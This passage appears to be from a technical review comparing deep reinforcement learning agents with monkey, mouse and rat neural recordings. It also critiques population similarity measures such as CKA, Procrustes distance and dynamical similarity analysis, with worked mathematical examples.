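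The recurrent agents' activity resembled that of monkey neurons, but they did not make the errors typical of people and monkeys. The agents without recurrence made those errors but kept time outside the network. Such errors suggest a noisy clock, whether the noise is in a brain or in a sequence of eye movements. The LSTM's clock had very little noise, so its measurements needed almost no correction. Adding noise to the LSTM might produce both the parietal-like activity and the human-like errors, but the researchers did not try this.

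The agents without recurrence also show that decoding time from a network's activity does not prove that the network contains a clock. Their networks could not store the interval, but their hidden units still carried information about it because they responded to what the agent saw, which depended on where it was looking. An agent without recurrence can therefore have a memory if its actions change what it sees next. The random-dot agents without recurrence could not remember in this way, because waiting had no effect on the dots.

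In a further test, Deverett and colleagues gave the LSTM fixed random weights and trained only the rest of the agent. It did as well as the fully trained version. The layers before the LSTM could presumably learn to send it useful signals, and the layers after it could learn to read its output. If the random LSTM's activity also rises and falls like an hourglass, then learning in the recurrent weights contributes little to the resemblance to parietal neurons, but the paper does not show that activity.

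### When to leave a patch

Before the random-dot study, *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) compared agents with the monkeys whose cingulate neurons had responded more and more strongly before the animals left a shrinking supply of juice. The agents moved around a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. Each patch gave about 1% less reward with each step an agent spent in it, and refilled when the agent entered the other one. The patch also darkened as it emptied, so the agent could see how much was left.

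The best time to leave follows from the marginal value theorem, which says that a forager should go when the patch's current reward rate falls to the average rate for the whole environment. If travel takes $\tau$ steps, the best number of steps $T$ in a patch satisfies

$$e^{-0.01T} = \frac{1}{T+\tau}\int_0^T e^{-0.01n}\,dn$$

The left side is the current reward rate, relative to a full patch, and the right side is the average rate over one stay and one journey. The solution is a stay of about 69 steps if travel takes 30 steps, and about 93 if it takes 60.

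The 12 agents also stayed longer when the patches were further apart, but on average they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem's optimal time. Training had taught them to discount future rewards, which makes a distant full patch less attractive. Once the researchers accounted for this discounting, the agents left only 0.9 steps late on average, which was not significantly different from optimal.

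The researchers then examined the 256 LSTM units of one agent. For each distance between patches, they sorted the visits into four groups by length. In an example unit, activity rose more steeply during visits that ended early, and this relation was significant for 19 consecutive steps. They found the same relation for 15 consecutive steps in a principal component that accounted for about 14% of the layer's variance. Cingulate activity in monkeys also rose more steeply before early departures.

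The agent matched the monkeys less closely when the researchers compared different travel distances. In monkeys, longer travel times slowed the rise in activity and widened the gap between its starting and final levels. In the agent, the gap widened but the slope did not change significantly. Wispinski and colleagues conclude that the agent adapts only by changing how far activity must rise to reach the threshold. Either change delays leaving, so the researchers could not have found this difference from behaviour alone.

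However, the evidence for an unchanged slope is fairly weak. The estimated slope was lower at longer distances, as in monkeys, in both the example unit ($p = 0.18$) and the principal component ($p = 0.13$). The slope may have changed by an amount too small for the test to detect. The researchers say that several other agents gave consistent results, but they published the analysis of only one.

The agent's movement might also explain the match within each distance. The monkeys indicated their choices on a computer screen, whereas the agent had to cross a patch to leave it. If a unit tracked the agent's position in the patch, its activity might rise faster on visits when the agent headed for the edge sooner. The difference in slope was already present around step 20, often long before the agent left, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Regressing the unit's activity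 on position and speed as well as visit length would help test this. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues for this kind of joint analysis of behaviour and activity, using agents that forage in much larger worlds.

Wispinski and colleagues caution that the agents and animals might not use evidence accumulation to forage. They cite Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden's finding that cingulate neurons signal variables that matter after a decision. If activity in the monkeys' neurons rises partly as a result of the decision to leave, a similar rise in an agent does little to show that the agent is accumulating evidence for leaving.

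### Counting with and without a built-in counter

In the mice that counted towers, hippocampal cells fired in sequence as the evidence grew. James Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues tested whether agents develop such sequences and whether these help them learn. Some of their agents had a standard recurrent layer, and others had a counter taken from a cognitive model.

The counter has two layers, neither of which learns. Units in the first layer decay at different rates $s$, but only when the count changes, so after $n$ towers a unit's activity is

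$$F_s(n) = e^{-sn}$$

The second layer combines these units with fixed weights. Each of its units has a preferred count $n^*$, and its activity is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{n}{n^*}\right)^k e^{-kn/n^*}$$

which is largest when $n = n^*$. The researchers set $k$ to 8. A unit that prefers five towers then has 41% of its maximum activity after three towers, 100% after five and 9% after ten. As the count rises, units with higher preferred counts take over, which produces a sequence.

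*Evidence accumulation in deep RL agents powered by a cognitive model* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj, 2022) used a very simple version of the task. The agent received only three inputs, which signalled a tower on the left, a tower on the right and the end of the track. The counter had a built-in way to subtract one side's count from the other's. Agents with this counter were the first to reach the maximum reward of 10, with only 724 trainable weights. Agents with a GRU layer had 100,624 trainable weights and reached 9.98 by the end of training. Agents with a plain recurrent layer stayed at about 4.5, no better than guessing.

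The researchers then lengthened the track from 300 steps to 10,000 without further training. The counter agents still got the full reward, while the GRU agents fell to 8.4. By design, the counter changes only when evidence arrives, so it cannot drift while the agent waits. When the researchers instead raised the maximum number of towers on each side from 14 to 30, both kinds of agent scored about 9.9.

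Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj (2023), in *Characterizing neural activity in cognitively inspired RL agents*, examined the units more closely. The counter produced hippocampus-like sequences, as its equations guarantee. Some GRU units also preferred particular amounts of evidence, although often more clearly for one side than the other. Such tuning can appear even in agents that never learn the task, as it did in some units of agents whose GRU layers had frozen random weights.

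Sequences were not necessary for success either. Agents with the counter's first layer and the subtraction, but without the second layer, also reached the maximum reward in the simple task. Their activity changed gradually with the evidence instead of passing from unit to unit.

*Incorporating a cognitive model for evidence accumulation into deep reinforcement learning agents* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and Tiganj, 2024) also tested a more realistic version, in which the agents saw images of the corridor. This version had no built-in subtraction, so the image-processing layers had to learn to turn the counter up for towers on one side and down for towers on the other. Agents with the full counter managed this, but now learned only about as fast as agents with GRU or LSTM layers. They still needed no trainable memory weights, compared with about 1.3 million for the GRU and 1.7 million for the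 LSTM. Agents with only the first layer of the counter and agents with a plain recurrent layer failed to learn within 12 million steps.

Only the agents with the full counter showed clear sequences. In GRU and LSTM layers, the activity of most units rose or fell steadily as the evidence grew, unlike that of the hippocampal cells. Sorting units by their peaks can create false sequences, but the researchers did this for every type of agent, so sorting cannot explain the difference.

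The counter agents had brain-like activity because their designers built it in, and these agents learned only what input to give the counter. The GRU and LSTM agents learned their own way of remembering, which used a different code and worked as well. Sequences like those in the hippocampus are therefore one good way to represent evidence, but training for reward does not reliably produce them.

How well the agents match the mice also depends on the measurement. In *Geometry of abstract learned knowledge in deep RL agents* (2024), Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and colleagues found that agents' activity on the towers task had a low-dimensional structure organised by the task variables, as the mice's activity did. A steady ramp and a sequence can both produce this structure, because in each case similar amounts of evidence produce similar patterns of population activity, which form an ordered curve.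 The two codes can therefore look alike at the population level but quite different in single units.

### Remembering where a journey began

In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) compared agents with rats in a maze. The rats started from the north or south arm and had to turn left or right at a junction. Under the egocentric rule, the rat always had to turn the same way to reach the reward. Under the allocentric rule, the reward stayed in one place in the room, so the correct turn depended on the starting arm.

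The agents moved through a grid and normally saw only nearby squares. Cues near the start showed which arm an agent was in but were out of sight at the junction. The researchers named the agents' two hidden layers after CA3 and CA1, two areas of the hippocampus. CA3 neurons have many recurrent connections, so one type of agent had a CA3 layer of 50 recurrent units (GRUs), while the other type had a CA3 layer without recurrence.

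The recurrent agents learned both rules, as the rats had. The agents without recurrence couldn't remember where they had started, so they learned to turn right every time, which was correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting arm. The recurrent agents could also handle a 32-step corridor after training on a 4-step one, which suggests that they held the cue in memory.

#### Separating the signals in a population

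The researchers compared the agents' CA1 layer with recordings from 612 CA1 neurons in five rats. They used demixed principal component analysis (dPCA), described in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of neural activity that vary most, whatever the cause, so one component may mix the effects of the rule, the outcome and the passage of time. dPCA uses the experimenter's labels to separate these effects.

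It starts from the average activity of each neuron at each moment in each condition. Suppose that at one moment a neuron fires at these rates, in spikes per second:

| | Correct trials | Incorrect trials |
|---|---|---|
| Allocentric rule | 12 | 8 |
| Egocentric rule | 6 | 6 |

The overall average is 8. The rule adds or subtracts 2, because the two rows average 10 and 6. The outcome adds or subtracts 1, because the columns average 9 and 7. Adding both effects to the average gives 11 for correct allocentric trials, but the neuron fires at 12. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which depends on the combination of rule and outcome. The variance across the four conditions is 6, of which the rule contributes 4, the outcome 1 and the interaction 1.

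With many neurons and moments, the same calculation splits the whole data set $X$ into parts:

$$X = \bar{X} + X_{\text{time}} + X_{\text{rule}} + X_{\text{outcome}} + X_{\text{interaction}}$$

The time part is the change over the trial that all conditions share, and the other parts can also vary over time. For each part $X_\phi$, dPCA looks for two sets of weights that minimise

$$\lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

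The decoder $D_\phi$ reduces the activity of all neurons to a few components, and the encoder $F_\phi$ uses these to reconstruct the chosen part. Separate weights for the two steps let the method isolate one signal without distorting the rest of the data too much. In practice, a penalty on large weights also reduces overfitting to noise.

Pedamonti and colleagues call the rule component "strategy" and the component that separates correct from incorrect trials "decision". For each component, they rescaled the agent's and the rats' curves to the same range and averaged the squared difference between them. The rescaling makes the curves comparable but removes any difference in signal strength.

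#### How well the agents matched the rats

The recurrent agents matched the rats' strategy and time components better than the agents without recurrence did. Both types of agent matched the decision component equally well. The interaction accounted for 17% of the variance in the rats, 13% in the recurrent agents and 37% in the agents without recurrence. The strategy component accounted for 37% of the variance in the rats and 27% in the recurrent agents.

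The rats and agents differed clearly after the reward, when the decision component continued to separate correct from incorrect trials in the rats but not in the agents. The researchers suggest that this is because rats take several seconds to eat, while agents receive their reward instantly, which is plausible. Their error score for this component does not include the difference, because it covered only the time before the reward.

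The researchers recorded the agents midway through learning, when their performance was closer to the rats'. This was reasonable because fully trained agents make too few errors to compare with correct trials. Even midway, the recurrent agents made no errors under the egocentric rule, so one of the four conditions had no data. The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the stage, and an earlier or later one might have matched better or worse. Reporting the error score throughout training would show how much the result depends on that choice.

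Recording during training also makes the strategy component harder to interpret. The agents learned the two rules in separate blocks and used a different set of outputs for each, so unlike the rats they did not have to work out which rule applied. If the weights changed between blocks, the same cue could produce different activity under each rule, and the strategy component would partly reflect learning. Running both rules with the weights frozen at the chosen stage would show whether it does.

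The recurrent agents may also have matched the rats' activity better because they succeeded at the task, more than because they were recurrent. The agents without recurrence never learned the allocentric rule, so one would not expect them to represent the two rules as the rats did. The researchers partly addressed this by letting other agents see the whole maze at all times. Agents with and without recurrence then learned both rules, but neither type matched the rats' activity well, so solving the task was not enough to produce a good match. However, these agents had different inputs as well as less need for memory. A cleaner control would keep the agents' original narrow view but show them the starting cue again at the junction.

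Recurrent agents with the full view matched the rats slightly better than those with the narrow view in how long they spent in each part of the maze, but their internal activity was less similar to the rats' neural activity. Choosing between the two agents by this behavioural measure would therefore have favoured the one with the worse neural match.

As in the timing study, the researchers froze a recurrent layer, but the maze agent failed to learn all the tasks. One possible reason is that the timing agent had several trainable layers before its frozen LSTM, whereas the maze agent fed its view directly into its frozen CA3 layer. Whether a random recurrent layer is good enough may therefore depend on how much the rest of the agent can learn to compensate.

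### When a match is only partial

The features that matched tend to be common to many mechanisms. Hourglass-like activity, ramps that predict an early departure and ordered patterns of evidence all show that an agent tracks something relevant to its task. The mismatches appeared when researchers compared more specific features, such as how the ramp changes when patches are further apart, or whether single units ramp or become active one after another. These features distinguish better between mechanisms, so a mismatch in one of them can outweigh a match in a more general feature.

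For example, suppose that ramps are steeper before early departures in 90% of agents that share the monkeys' foraging mechanism and in 45% of agents that don't. Finding steeper ramps doubles the odds of a shared mechanism. Suppose also that the slope stays the same across distances in 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Finding a constant slope divides the odds by three. If the two findings are independent, together they lower the odds by a third, even though the first is a real match.

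Examining more features also makes a chance match more likely. If an agent with an unrelated mechanism had a 50% chance of matching each of five independent features, it would match at least one 97% of the time. A list of matches is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the features that failed to match. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the features in advance, or by scoring whole populations, as others have done with a virtual rodent, a simulated rat body controlled by a network.

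## Measures that compare whole populations

Population measures compare the activity of all the units with that of all the recorded neurons and give a single score, so researchers don't have to pick one ramping unit and one ramping neuron. Most compare the geometry of the activity, and a newer family compares its dynamics. A score is harder to cherry-pick than an example unit, but it doesn't show what matched, so it helps to know what can raise it for the wrong reasons.

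The geometric measures start from two tables. $X$ holds the neural data, with one row for each time point in each condition and one column for each neuron. $Y$ holds the agent's activity, with rows for the same time points and conditions and one column for each unit. Every column has a mean of zero. The Frobenius norm of a table, $\lVert X \rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

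### Predicting neurons from units

Linear regression predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of all the units:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert_F^2 \qquad\qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X - YB^* \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

The table $B$ holds the weights, $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large ones, and $R^2$ is the share of the neural variance that the units explain. The score does not depend on which unit carries a signal, what else the units do, or, without the penalty, how strong the signal is. An agent whose activity contains everything in the neurons and much more therefore still gets a perfect score, although the neurons would predict its units poorly.

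A regression with many free weights can fit almost any data. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses one dataset whose neural table had 462 rows and 278 columns. If $Y$ were noise of the same size, regression without a penalty would still reach an $R^2$ of about 0.60 on average. Researchers therefore fit the weights on some conditions and test them on others.

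The regression weights can also perform the computation the researcher is looking for, and testing on new conditions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent stores its last three samples in three separate units and never adds them. A regression that gives each unit a weight of 1 turns them into a running sum and predicts an accumulating neuron perfectly.

### Comparing distances, similarities and shapes

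Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no weights from units to neurons. For each system, the researcher calculates how far apart the population's activity is in every pair of conditions, then compares the two lists of distances:

$$D^X_{ij} = d(\bar{x}_i, \bar{x}_j) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}(D^X, D^Y)$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average population activity in condition $i$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The score does not depend on which units carry the pattern. It also stays the same if the agent represents left the way the monkey represents right, as long as the distances match.

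Averaging each condition over time can remove the difference between encoding and accumulation. Take the two idealised units from the random-dot task, one firing at $20 + 40C$ and the other at $20 + 100Ct$. Over the first 0.8 seconds both average $20 + 40C$, so their distances are identical and RSA gives a perfect match. The same two datasets can also get different scores from different versions of RSA. Cloos and colleagues found that two common versions are not equivalent, one comparing the distances by their correlation and the other by the cosine of the angle between them.

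Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities in place of distances. The table $XX^\top$ has an entry for every pair of rows in $X$, and the entry is large when the population was in similar states. CKA measures how far this table overlaps with the agent's:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F \, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F}$$

Rotating the activity of either population, or multiplying all of it by a constant, leaves the score unchanged. Procrustes distance has the same freedom but calculates the match differently. It looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the agent's points as close as possible to the neurons' points. In its angular form it is

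$$\theta(X,Y) = \min_Q \arccos \frac{\langle X, YQ \rangle}{\lVert X \rVert_F \lVert Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\langle X, YQ \rangle$ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The score $1 - 2\theta/\pi$ is 1 for a perfect match.

CKA depends heavily on whatever varies most. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens when one principal component of a dataset becomes noise of the same variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$ and the noise replaces component $k$, then approximately

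$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad\qquad \cos\theta \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose that elapsed time accounts for 90% of the variance in a neural population and accumulated evidence for 10%. An agent that reproduces the timing but has only noise in place of the evidence gets a CKA of 0.99 and a Procrustes score of 0.71. Someone who reports only the CKA could easily conclude that this agent accumulates evidence as the brain does.

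Procrustes distance has the opposite weakness, because it counts differences in shape that may be unrelated to mechanism. For example, an LSTM's hidden state compresses the large values of its cell state, so no rotation turns one into the other, even though both come from the same units at the same moments.

All these measures also leave out the order of events. Shuffling the time points of both datasets in the same way would not change CKA or Procrustes distance, and it would change the regression only through how the data are split for testing. The measures show whether the two populations have similar activity patterns at matching moments, but not how one state leads to the next.

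### The virtual rodent

The largest comparison of this kind involves movement instead of decisions. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, filmed rats moving freely in an arena and tracked 23 points on their bodies. They recorded from the motor cortex in three rats and, in three others, from the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper area also involved in movement. They then trained an agent to move a simulated rat skeleton the way the real rats had moved.

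Fifty times per second, the agent received the current state of its body and the movements the real rat was about to make, usually over the next 100 milliseconds. An encoder compressed this information into 60 numbers. A decoder used these numbers and the state of the body to produce forces at 38 places on the skeleton. The agent received more reward when its position, posture and speed matched the rat's more closely. It therefore had to learn inverse dynamics, or how to work out the forces that produce a desired movement. After training on about 840 five-second clips, it could also imitate movements it had not seen, so the researchers could run it on all 607 hours of recordings.

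For each neuron, they fitted a regression suited to spike counts to predict how many spikes it would fire in each 20-millisecond window. One set of predictors came from the rat's movement: joint angles, the positions of body parts, the speeds of both, and forces estimated from the simulation. Another came from the layers of the agent's network. They scored each prediction by how much more probable it made new data than a constant firing rate did.

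Among the movement variables, posture predicted neural activity best, but the network predicted it better in both brain areas. It did so even though the simulated body strayed slightly from the real rat's movements, which put the network at a disadvantage. The first recurrent layer of the decoder gave the network's best predictions. RSA gave the same ranking. The researchers averaged activity within each type of behaviour, such as walking, rearing or grooming, and found that the distances between behaviours in the neural data were closer to those in the network than to those in any movement variable. Agents that imitated the rats better also matched the neural activity better.

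In an *Author Correction* (2025), Aldarondo and colleagues reported that a software error had dropped spikes from some neurons and so excluded many usable ones. The corrected data contain 2,654 neurons from the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from 843. The researchers repeated the analyses and found effects of similar size.

Aldarondo and colleagues say only that the match is consistent with these brain areas computing inverse dynamics. They point out that some combination of movement variables should in principle predict the neurons equally well, since the network calculates its activity from movements. The regressions on movement used one kind of variable at a time, whereas a network layer mixes many. A nonlinear mixture of inputs can predict neurons better than the separate inputs do, whatever function the mixture serves.

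Two controls make the inverse-dynamics interpretation more plausible. When the researchers trained agents on bodies with altered mass or unusually heavy or light heads, the agents often imitated the rats less well, and many also predicted neural activity less well. The match therefore depends partly on the physics of a realistic body. The researchers also trained networks to predict the result of an action, or future postures from past ones, and these matched neural activity less well. But these networks learned by supervision while the agent learned by reward, which the researchers acknowledge could explain some of the difference.

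The agent's designers already knew its function, because they had given it the inputs, outputs and reward of an inverse dynamics problem, and they used it to interpret the brain. For someone who wants to interpret an agent, the result mainly shows that a population score can favour one function over others when the researcher has trained networks for each. It reveals little about how the decoder's recurrent layers turn a desired movement into forces.

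### What counts as a high score

A score of 0.6 can be good or poor, depending on what other comparisons would have produced. Noise in the recordings is one limit on the score. Suppose the signal in a neuron's averaged firing rate has a variance of 6 and the noise has a variance of 4. A model that predicts the signal perfectly explains 60% of the total variance, so the noise ceiling is 0.6. To estimate this ceiling, researchers divide the trials of each condition into two halves, average each half and correlate the results. If each half's average has a noise variance of 4, the expected correlation is 6/10, which is also 0.6.

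Cloos and colleagues divided the neurons of one dataset into separate groups and scored the groups against each other. If a model scores as high against the neurons as these groups do against each other, its activity is indistinguishable, by that measure, from the activity of other neurons in the same area. A model that scores lower may still capture a good deal of the neurons' activity, but it lacks something that the neurons share.

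Comparisons should also include a lower benchmark, because neural activity often rises and falls in the same way on every trial, whatever the stimulus or the choice. Cloos and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all conditions, which keeps the shared time course and removes everything that depends on the task variables. They then scored this condition-independent version against the original data. If the shared time course accounts for 80% of the variance, this baseline has an $R^2$ of 0.8 even though it contains no information about the evidence. An agent that scores 0.75 would then fit the data worse than the baseline.

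They applied both baselines to recurrent networks trained with supervised learning on a task where monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of dots. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex and the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements. The similarity measures differed on which networks were most like the neurons and on whether the networks beat the baselines. A study that reports one measure without baselines could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a study that used another measure on the same data.

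To find out what a high score guarantees, the researchers then used artificial data instead of networks. For each of five neural datasets from monkeys, they started with a table of random numbers of the same size and repeatedly adjusted the numbers to raise one similarity score. As the score rose, they tested how well a decoder could read the task variables from the artificial data, and how well the data reproduced each principal component of the neural activity.

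In the prefrontal data, the score at which the artificial data carried roughly as much task information as the neurons ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also depended on the dataset. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough in the prefrontal data, but a score above 0.8 was needed in the frontal eye field data. For CKA, and for regression with neither a penalty nor testing on new conditions, no score was enough in the frontal eye field data. Even when these scores were close to 1, a decoder was less accurate at telling whether the monkey was judging colour or motion from the artificial data than from the neurons. Some versions of regression with both safeguards failed in the same way.

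This follows from the formula for CKA. The artificial data acquired the largest components first, and CKA was already high before the smaller ones appeared. Random data with the same variances gave nearly the same curves, so the order depended almost entirely on how the variance was distributed. In the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but Procrustes scores could vary widely when CKA was high.

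This shows what differences a score can miss, but not how often trained agents have them. An agent that has learned the colour-and-motion task must somehow represent which feature to judge, a constraint that doesn't apply to artificial numbers. How the researchers adjusted the numbers may also have affected which components appeared first. But an agent could easily represent the evidence in a small component that differs completely from the monkey's, and the difference would barely affect the CKA score. A sensible check is to remove the shared time course from both datasets and score what remains.

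### The same rule in different coordinates

Topological conjugacy, the strict version of "same dynamics", can be written as an equation. Let $f$ be the rule that takes one system from its present state to its next, and let $g$ be the rule of another system. They are conjugate if there is a one-to-one relabelling $h$, continuous in both directions, such that for every state $x$

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$$

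Running the first system for one step and then relabelling its state must give the same result as relabelling the state first and then running the second system for one step. Suppose that an accumulator without input leaks 10% per step, so that $f(s) = 0.9s$, and that another network represents the same quantity as $u = s^3$. The second network's update is then $g(u) = 0.9^3u = 0.729u$. Starting from $s = 2$, both orders give $u = 5.832$.

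Conjugacy is a fairly loose notion of sameness. A network that leaks 10% per step is conjugate to one that leaks 27%. Neither is conjugate to a perfect accumulator, because no relabelling can turn states that shrink towards zero into states that stay where they are. Conjugacy therefore distinguishes leaky, perfect and amplifying accumulation, but two conjugate systems may retain evidence for very different lengths of time. A researcher interested in the time constant has to compare it separately.

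### Dynamical similarity analysis

Nobody can try every possible relabelling of a hundred units. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), proposed an approximate solution called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It relies on Bernard Koopman's 1931 result that a nonlinear system becomes linear when described with enough measurements. For example, the rule that takes $x$ to $0.9x$ and $y$ to $0.5y + 0.3x^2$ is nonlinear. If one also tracks $z = x^2$, then $y$ goes to $0.5y + 0.3z$ and $z$ goes to $0.81z$, and all three equations are linear. In general the exact description needs infinitely many measurements, so researchers approximate it with a finite number.

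DSA has five steps:

1. Record the activity of each system over many trials, at regular time steps.
2. Place each moment's activity next to the activity at a number of earlier moments. These past values act as the extra measurements, and they also carry traces of neurons that nobody recorded.
3. Reduce this long list to its $r$ strongest components.
4. Use regression to find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the components at the next time step from the present ones.
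5. Compare the matrices of the two systems.

For the last step, the researchers look for the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the two matrices most alike:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

Ordinary Procrustes analysis rotates a set of points. Here $A$ describes movement between points, so $C$ appears twice to rotate both the start and the end of each movement.

One of their tests concerns evidence accumulation. They simulated three kinds of noisy network: one that amplifies evidence until it settles in one of two states, one that keeps it, and one that leaks it. They chose the inputs so that the average activity was practically the same in all three. The toy agent shows how this can happen. If a perfect accumulator receives an input of 1 at every step, its sums are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An accumulator that leaks 10% of its sum at each step has the same sums if its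 inputs are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. But when noise pushes both sums up, the extra amount lasts in the perfect accumulator and fades in the leaky one. Procrustes analysis of the averages couldn't separate the three kinds of network, because averaging removes the single-trial fluctuations that distinguish them. A classifier using DSA scores identified them almost perfectly.

Ostrow and colleagues also trained 240 networks of several architectures to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. Earlier work had shown that such networks all learn eight stable states, arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, but DSA scores were close to zero for every pair. In another test, the researchers distorted a simulated ring of states, and the DSA score barely changed until they cut the ring open.

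A separate comparison by Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, gave less clear-cut results. They added different noise to the same chaotic trajectory and varied the noise's strength. The DSA score changed by 0.017, compared with 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes distance, an advantage they call very slight. DSA was also the furthest from zero, although the underlying trajectory was the same. The measures differed more on networks that had practised various parts of a task before learning the whole. Only DSA ranked these networks by how much of the final dynamics they should already have acquired. DSA thus seems better for ranking networks than for determining whether two are the same.

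Dynamical similarity analysis is also slow. One comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Comparing every pair among 240 networks takes 28,680 comparisons, or about ten days of computing at 30 seconds each if they run one after another. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the procedure in two ways. First, it estimates the number of components from the noise in the data, so researchers don't have to find it by trial and error. In a test with three underlying variables spread over 128 noisy measurements, this method found the correct number at moderate noise levels. Second, it offers three faster ways to search for $C$ that don't restore an exact rotation after every small adjustment. All three were faster than the original in every test, but they still look for a rotation or something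 very close to one.

### Why a rotation is the wrong test

In *Beyond DSA* (2026), Godara, Tay and Mattar prove that a perfect match under rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. Two small matrices show why it isn't necessary:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the system $F$, one quantity, $a$, keeps 90% of its value at each step, and another, $b$, keeps 50%. We can also describe this system using $a + b$ and $b$. At each step, $a + b$ becomes $0.9a + 0.5b$, which equals $0.9(a+b) - 0.4b$. This is the first row of $G$, so $F$ and $G$ are the same system in different coordinates.

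No rotation can turn one matrix into the other, because rotations preserve the Frobenius norm, which is $\sqrt{1.06} \approx 1.03$ for $F$ and $\sqrt{1.22} \approx 1.10$ for $G$. The smallest distance that any rotation or reflection achieves is 0.31. A system that amplifies $a$ by 10% at each step and halves $b$, as $F$ does, is at a distance of only 0.2 from $F$, although its activity grows without limit while that of $F$ dies away. By this formula, a system with different behaviour is therefore closer to $F$ than $G$ is, even though $G$ is $F$ in skewed coordinates.

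DSA's third step rescales the components to equal variance. This would remove the skew in the example if both datasets covered the same states and the researcher kept all the components, but it does not generally remove a nonlinear distortion. Godara and colleagues tested the full procedure on simple systems that decay towards a fixed point, each paired with a copy whose states they had relabelled along a wavy curve. Every pair was conjugate by design, so the distance should have stayed near zero. After adjustment for the number of components, the DSA distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 once the curve was noticeably wavy.

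They use systems made of random sequences to show that a perfect match isn't sufficient for conjugacy. In one system, the states are all endless sequences of coin flips, and each time step shifts a sequence by one place. The other system does the same with rolls of a three-sided die. Koopman's complete linear descriptions of the two systems are identical up to a rotation in infinitely many dimensions. But the coin system has two states that a shift leaves unchanged, all heads and all tails, while the die system has three. A one-to-one relabelling would have to pair unchanging states with each other, so the systems cannot be conjugate. The comparison already uses every possible measurement, so adding more would not distinguish them.

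A simple repair would be to allow every invertible matrix in place of rotations. Ostrow and colleagues mention this option for cases where only conjugacy is of interest, and it would give a distance of zero for $F$ and $G$. But it would not help with the coin and the die, and the result would no longer be a proper distance. Godara and colleagues instead propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which starts from the relabelling. The researcher supplies a family of candidates $h_\theta$, such as curves whose waviness depends on $\theta$. For each candidate, regression finds the matrix $P_\theta$ that converts measurements of the first system into measurements of the relabelled one. The score is the smallest remaining mismatch:

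$$d_{\mathrm{CSA}}(F,G) = \inf_\theta \frac{\lVert P_\theta F - G P_\theta \rVert_F}{\lVert P_\theta \rVert_F}$$

In the example, the matrix $P$ that changes $(a, b)$ to $(a+b, b)$ has rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both $PF$ and $GP$ then have rows $(0.9, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, so the score is zero. In the test with wavy curves, CSA distances never exceeded about 0.08.

CSA succeeded under very favourable conditions, since every experiment used systems with a single variable and a family of relabellings that contained the true one. Someone comparing an agent with a monkey doesn't know which family to supply. If the family is too narrow, two conjugate systems will look different, and if it is very flexible, the search becomes difficult and may fit noise. Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks for larger systems but did not test them. They present CSA as a way to clarify what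 a test of conjugacy requires, which is its main use for now.

Their proof removes the general justification for reading DSA rankings as evidence of conjugacy, though it does not invalidate the rankings themselves. A researcher can still calibrate the score for a particular task by building a perfect accumulator, a leaky one and an extrema detector, adding realistic noise, and checking that DSA separates the three while grouping differently distorted copies of each. If DSA fails on these systems, whose mechanisms are known, its score for an agent and a monkey is not evidence about whether they share a mechanism.

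### Inputs and missing neurons

DSA was designed for systems that run by themselves, whereas an agent that judges moving dots receives evidence at every step. If two identical agents watch different stimuli, the fitted matrices may differ because they mix the agents' own dynamics with the effects of the input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, separate the two by fitting

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

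where $u_t$ is the input. They then compare the matrices $A$, which describe the systems' own dynamics, and the matrices $B$, which describe how input changes the state.

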